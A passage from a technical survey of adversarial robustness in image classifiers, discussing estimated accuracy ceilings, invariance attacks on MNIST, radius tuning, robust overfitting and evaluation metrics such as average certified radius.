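| Gradient attack, radius 8/255 | 50.5% | 51.4% |
| Gradient attack, radius 16/255 | 24.9% | 22.7% |
| Square attack, radius 16/255 | 32.0% | 31.2% |

Allowing the prediction to shift improved ordinary accuracy but lowered the score against the larger gradient attack, as expected if that attack had really changed the class of some pictures. But the score also fell slightly against the Square attack, which doesn't use gradients and which the researchers judged to leave the class unchanged. The model may therefore have lost a little real robustness too. Nobody relabelled these images, so the two explanations can't be separated.

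### The estimated ceiling and current scores

If some attacked images no longer fit their labels, a model that sees what people see can't reach 100% on the standard test. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the limit in a second way, by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models. They trained networks of eight sizes on different amounts of artificial images and fitted the loss to

A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

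where N is the number of parameters in the network, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants. As N and D grow, the first two terms shrink toward zero and only E remains.

With artificial images as good as real ones, they estimated E at 0.48, which means a robust accuracy of about 90%. This is close to the human estimate, and they took the agreement as evidence that invalid images cause the limit. But a different version of their formula gave an E of 0.52, or about 87% accuracy. Reaching human performance would take around 10³⁰ computing operations, nearly a billion times as many as their best model used, so the prediction extends far beyond the data. The human estimate also includes ordinary labelling mistakes. The agreement is suggestive, but could be partly luck.

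Scores have risen only slightly since then. In April 2026, the public leaderboard RobustBench still ranked the 2024 model first for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 73.71%. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it as the leader. MeanSparse, a modified version of the 2024 model, scores 75.28% against AutoAttack but only 73.10% against an attack adapted to its defence. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) calls MeanSparse the most robust model and gives only the higher figure.

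The leaderboard doesn't include a higher result from 2025. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues reached 74.97% accuracy against AutoAttack and 95.76% on ordinary images. They used a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a set of patches, and trained it for a long time on artificial images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) reports that using an image generator's internal representations as an extra training signal improves robustness on CIFAR-10 and two other datasets.

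The best of these scores is about 15 percentage points below the estimated ceiling, so they are all too low to test the estimate. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) repeats the claims that there is a plateau near 90% and that invalid images explain it, but it cites the 2024 study for both.

The ceiling may also be lower than 90% for better models. Bartoldson and colleagues labelled images produced by attacking one model, which was far from perfect. If the reasoning for flat boundaries applies here too, attacks on a better-aligned model would change the true class of more photographs. A model could exceed its ceiling only by keeping the original label for some pictures that now show something else.

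## How tuning to a fixed radius can inflate a robustness score

On handwritten digits, some models have already passed such a ceiling. If the radius is larger than an input's true margin, some perturbations within it change the input's true class. The standard test still uses the original labels, so a model that keeps its original answer on these perturbed inputs is marked correct when it is wrong, which inflates its robustness score.

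### Attacks on sensitivity and on invariance

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two attacks on a correctly classified input. A *sensitivity attack*, the usual kind, changes the model's output and supposedly leaves the true label unchanged. An *invariance attack* changes the true label but not the model's output. The altered input must clearly belong to another class, so making a digit unreadable doesn't count.

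An earlier example is the perturbation (−1.2, +0.9) of the peach at (1, 0.5), which crosses only the true boundary.

No radius can rule out both kinds of attack if distance doesn't match the true labels. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance *aligned* if, from any input, every input with the same label is closer than every input with a different label. Euclidean distance is misaligned even in the peach example. Lowering the softness of the peach at (1, 0.5) by 1.1 makes it unripe, but lowering its redness by 2, a larger change, leaves it just as ripe.

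Suppose a developer trains a model to give the same answer everywhere within some radius of this peach. If the radius is 1 or less, the model may still misclassify the equally ripe peach at distance 2. If the radius is above 1, the model has to label some unripe peaches "ripe". Setting a separate radius for each peach doesn't help, because both problems arise around this one peach.

Small perturbations can also change the true label of a photograph. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet picture with a pineapple, using a perturbation of Euclidean length 19. Random noise of the same length was imperceptible.

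An aligned distance would remove the conflict, but they prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Given an aligned distance, someone could take one labelled example of each class and give every new input the label of the nearest one. This would always be right, because the example from the input's own class would be closer than the others. Conversely, a perfect classifier provides an aligned distance, which is 0 between inputs with the same label and 1 otherwise.

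The lemma concerns full alignment, which is a very strict requirement. It means that a photo of a black cat at night must be closer to a photo of a white kitten in the snow than to any photo of a dog. A robustness test only has to compare each test image with similar ones, so a distance that isn't fully aligned could still be useful.

### Features that are too robust

Tramèr and colleagues use an artificial dataset to show how a model can be far too invariant and still do well on ordinary test data. The true label is the sign of one feature, x₁, which is either 1/2 or −1/2. A second feature, x₂, is either 1 or −1 and is almost unrelated to the label in general. But datasets often leave out unusual cases, so x₂ might match the label in 99% of the collected examples.

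A model that uses only x₂ has a boundary orthogonal to the true one. Such models were easy to fool in earlier examples, but this one appears very robust. Under the maximum norm, a radius of 0.99 is too small to reverse the sign of x₂, but more than enough to reverse the sign of x₁ and change the true label. The table compares this model with the true rule, ignoring the full dataset's labelling mistakes and many weak features.

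| | Uses only x₁ (the true rule) | Uses only x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 100% | 99% |
| Standard robust accuracy, radius 0.99 | 0% | 99% |
| Accuracy under label-preserving attacks | 100% | 99% |
| Accuracy when the attacked input's own label counts | 100% | 0% |

The standard score ranks the two models in the wrong order. Allowing only label-preserving attacks corrects the true rule's score but doesn't expose the other model's weakness. Only the error-region definition, used in the last row, exposes it.

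Real datasets can contain such features too. For example, Tramèr and colleagues point out that the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 in MNIST, even when an attacker can change each pixel by 0.4. This number would presumably help little if the digits were written and photographed in many different ways.

### Turning one digit into another

To test real models, Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits so that people would read them differently. They first used an automated method. For each of 100 test images, it found a similar training image of a different digit, which could be slightly rotated, shifted, sheared or resized to fit. It then changed the brightness of each pixel in the test image toward that of the matching pixel by up to 0.3 or 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another version changed only a few pixels, but by any amount.

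One of the researchers also altered 50 random test images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit on changes to each pixel. Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who labelled the altered image agreed on a new digit.

| Perturbation | Images that people read as a new digit |
|---|---|
| A few pixels (about 26 on average when successful), automated | 55% |
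| Up to 0.3 per pixel, automated | 21% |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel, by hand | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, automated | 37% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel, by hand | 88% |

People made almost no mistakes on the unaltered digits. They all gave the same answer for 98 of the 100 digits, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

The researchers then tested the altered images on a model with a proven accuracy of at least 87% on the test set under any perturbation of up to 0.4 per pixel. The model gave 96% of the 100 automatically altered images their original label, but its labels matched people's on only about 60% of them (the paper reports both 60% and 63%). On the images altered by hand, its labels matched people's 12% of the time, about the rate expected from random guessing.

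The proof is correct, but it applies to the original labels. A model that classified the hand-made images as people did would change its answer for at least 88% of them, so its standard robust accuracy on those digits could be at most 12%. This ceiling is imprecise because it comes from only 50 images, but it is clearly far below 87%. The certified model could score that high only by misclassifying digits that had changed.

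It is fair to judge the model on pictures that someone designed to change class, because robustness concerns the worst perturbation within the radius, and these perturbations were all within it.

Models with higher robustness scores generally did worse on the altered digits. The table includes a network with no defence, the Binary-ABS defence, which rounds each pixel to black or white, and a network trained adversarially at a radius of 0.3. The last two columns cover only the automatically altered images that people read as a new digit.

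| Model | Standard robust accuracy at 0.3 | Standard robust accuracy at 0.4 | Agreement with people at 0.3 | Agreement with people at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0% | 0% | 33% | 51% |
| Binary-ABS | 77% | 60% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained | 92% | 7% | 0% | 16% |

The percentages in the last two columns appear to come from only 21 and 37 images, so small differences mean little. But Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks at radii from 0 to 0.4 and found that agreement with people fell as the training radius grew. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse on these images than an undefended network.

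### Peculiarities of MNIST

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper by the same five researchers, had already suggested that some defences with very high scores were "likely over-fitting to peculiarities of MNIST". One peculiarity is that almost every pixel is close to black or white, so a model can round each pixel to one or the other before classifying the image and lose hardly any accuracy. Rounding also removes most changes smaller than 0.5, so the model appears very robust. But an attacker can draw a grey 4 over a faded 1, and rounding will turn the image back into a 1.

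Unlike overfitting to a test set, this problem wouldn't show up on a new set of MNIST digits. Those digits would also have black and white pixels, so the model would do just as well on them.

Jacobsen and colleagues also describe a model that fails in both ways. It has to tell apart points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The model measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores ten of the coordinates, and it still classifies nearly all ordinary test points correctly. An attacker can move a typical point from the inner sphere to the outer one by changing only the ignored coordinates, with a perturbation of length about 0.7. This changes the true label but not the model's output. An attacker can also move a point along the outer sphere, putting more of its length into the ignored coordinates, until the model places it on the inner one. The model would therefore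 look perfect on the inner sphere if tested only for sensitivity attacks, and on the outer sphere if tested only for invariance attacks.

### Scores that hold at only one radius

A model may also be robust at the radius used in training but fragile just beyond it. The network that Tramèr and colleagues trained at 0.3 had robust accuracy of 92% at that radius and 7% at 0.4. Some drop is appropriate, since many digits can change class at 0.4. But the network agreed with people on only 16% of the automatically generated images that had changed class, so real changes of class probably don't explain the whole drop.

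*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) recommends plotting robust error at every radius, which gives a *robustness curve*. Risse and colleagues examined models trained at a radius of 0.1 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. Both curves changed slope at about 0.1, which they suggest could be a sign of overfitting to the training radius. Training may have moved the learned boundary just far enough from the data to pass a test at that radius.

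Adversarial training is meant to move the boundary at least as far as the bend in the curve, so the bend doesn't prove that anything is wrong. Whether the model should be robust beyond that point depends on the true boundary. The bend does show that a score at 0.1 is weak evidence of robustness at 0.12.

The choice of radius can also determine which model looks best. Risse and colleagues compared four robust training methods on CIFAR-10 and found that standard adversarial training had the lowest robust error at a radius of 1/255 (38%) but the highest at 8/255 (92%). Of the 22 robustness papers they reviewed from three leading conferences, 12 reported results at only one radius. Using a single radius is still common in recent work, such as *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, which uses 8/255.

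Researchers could try to choose a radius by measuring how far apart the classes are. Among 10,000 MNIST images, Risse and colleagues found that the closest two with different labels were 0.88 apart under the maximum norm. They considered it reasonable to expect robustness at 0.3, but at that radius, careful editing changed what people saw in about a quarter of the digits. The gap between classes is misleading because the dataset has no images in between. A model can fit these images perfectly at any radius below 0.44, so researchers can't tell from training that 0.4 is too large.

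Attacks at the usual radius change the true label of few CIFAR-10 images, but Tramèr and colleagues expect the conflict between resisting perturbations and detecting real label changes to affect photographs once models become robust at larger radii.

### Robust overfitting is a separate problem

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that continuing adversarial training at the same radius can make a model less robust on new images, even as it becomes more robust on the training images. This is called "robust overfitting", and it is a different problem from tuning to a fixed radius. The table gives robust test error under the maximum norm.

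| Dataset | Radius | Lowest error during training | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

Robust overfitting lowers the test score, while tuning to a radius that is too large can raise it. To limit robust overfitting, Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 training images and stopped training when robust error on them was lowest. For a smaller CIFAR-10 network, this gave a test error of 46.9%, close to the 46.7% they got by choosing the stopping point on the test set itself. None of the other methods they tried, such as penalising large weights or masking parts of the training images, did better on its own. Tuning to a radius needs a different remedy, because a held-out set like this has images from the same source as the test set and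 attacks of the same size, so it can't detect the problem.

Early stopping had also made some newer methods look better than they were. TRADES, for example, had a reported error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers considered a large improvement. Rice and colleagues found that standard adversarial training did just as well if they stopped it early. When they ran TRADES to the end, its error also rose, to 50.6%.

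Robust overfitting depends partly on the radius. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares CIFAR-10 models trained at radii from 2/255 to 8/255 and finds that overfitting is mild at the smallest radius and more severe at larger ones. Perturbations that change the true label might contribute, but they probably don't fully explain it, because Donhauser and colleagues found similar overfitting in linear models without such perturbations.

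In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) trace it to training images that a given network can't learn to classify robustly. For each of four network designs, they trained 60 models on CIFAR-10, using six methods, and checked each model at its most robust point. Under attack, all 60 ResNet-18 models failed on the same 5,217 training images, compared with 1,559 for a much larger network. In their theory, a network that can't use the features it needs for these images instead memorises random details of them, which an attacker can then exploit.

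To test this, they replaced up to 20% of the learnable images in a training set with unlearnable ones. Robust overfitting got worse as the share increased. They also studied distillation, in which a network learns from the probabilities that another robust network, the teacher, assigns to each class. Robust accuracy fell by an average of 7.23 percentage points between its peak and the end of training when the teacher was confident about the unlearnable images, but by only 0.53 points when the teacher was unsure about them.

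The two teachers differed in other ways, but a wider comparison of public models also found that students became more robust when their teachers were less certain about these images. The explanation is plausible for small networks. Because larger networks can learn these images, Lee and Chung conclude that the images are not faulty. However, a large network might succeed on some of them by keeping a label that no longer fits the attacked image, and only human labels could rule that out.

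Researchers haven't settled on one explanation for robust overfitting. *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists several others, including the stability of the training process and limits on what networks can represent. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to the usual form of adversarial training, in which the attacker and the model use the same loss. It proposes an attacker that directly maximises how far a wrong class's score exceeds the correct class's score, and reports that this eliminates robust overfitting in its experiments.

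### What each remedy can detect

Testing at several radii can show that a model is robust only up to the radius used in training. It can't detect excessive invariance, because it still uses the original labels at every radius. The MNIST network that Tramèr and colleagues trained at 0.4 had a robust accuracy of 93% at 0.3 and 90% at 0.4. In a test across radii, it would look better than the network trained at 0.3, although agreement with people generally got worse as the training radius increased.

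Averaging the radii can make the problem worse. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) studies a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an input and outputs the most common answer. The more often the answers agree, the larger the radius at which the defence can guarantee its output. Researchers often average this radius over a test set, counting it as zero when the answer is wrong.

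A model that always gives the same answer can get an arbitrarily high average certified radius if the defence uses enough noisy copies of each input. Suppose there are two equally common classes, the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the defence uses 200 copies. The constant model then averages 0.913, although it is wrong on half of all inputs. A model that correctly classifies 90% of the noisy copies of every input averages 0.909. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting how the model's accuracy on noisy copies is distributed across inputs, which would expose the constant model.

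Human relabelling can detect excessive invariance directly, but only if people label images on which the model's answer did not change. Bartoldson and colleagues instead relabelled images that had fooled their model. The result also depends on how the perturbations are found. At a radius of 0.4 on MNIST, the automated method changed the label people gave to 37% of the digits, while editing by hand changed 88%, so relabelling only the automated images would have missed most of the problem.

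Label-preserving constraints stop a test from penalising a model for following a real change of class. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, replace the fixed radius with a measure that depends on direction. For each direction u in which the true label eventually changes, let g(u) be the distance to the true boundary. The *threat* of a perturbation δ is

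the largest value of max(δ·u, 0) / g(u) over all such directions.

They prove that no perturbation with a threat below 1 changes the true label. If the true boundary is flat and the inputs have no other limits, a perturbation at an angle ψ to the shortest path across it can be up to 2m*/(1 + cos ψ) long. For the peach at (1, 0.5), this allows a length of 1 straight toward the true boundary, 1.25 in the direction of the steepest attack, and 2 if only redness changes. The steepest attack fools the model at any length above 1, so a test that uses this limit would find it, while a Euclidean test with a radius of 1 would not. The limit still excludes changes in redness larger than 2, even though redness never affects ripeness.

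Since nobody can calculate the true boundary for photographs, Muthukumar and colleagues use up to 50 training images from each of the other classes. They assume that the label changes halfway between the test image and each of these. In tests on ImageNet, the measure separated most of the common corruptions, such as blur and noise, from real changes of class, which the maximum norm couldn't do. But the halfway point is a guess, and these corruptions weren't designed to exploit it. Even an exact version would miss excessive invariance, as the model that uses only x₂ shows, so the measure needs to be combined with tests in which the class really changes.

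Data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images, is mainly used to improve training, but it can also signal that the radius is too large. Tramèr and colleagues trained networks on MNIST digits that an attacker could rotate and shift slightly before changing the pixels. The rotated and shifted digits fill some of the space between classes that the centred, upright originals leave empty. High robust accuracy became harder to achieve as the radius grew, because it required keeping the original label for pictures that looked like other digits. These networks matched human labels on altered digits more often than networks trained without the rotations and shifts, but those trained at large radii still did worse than an undefended network.
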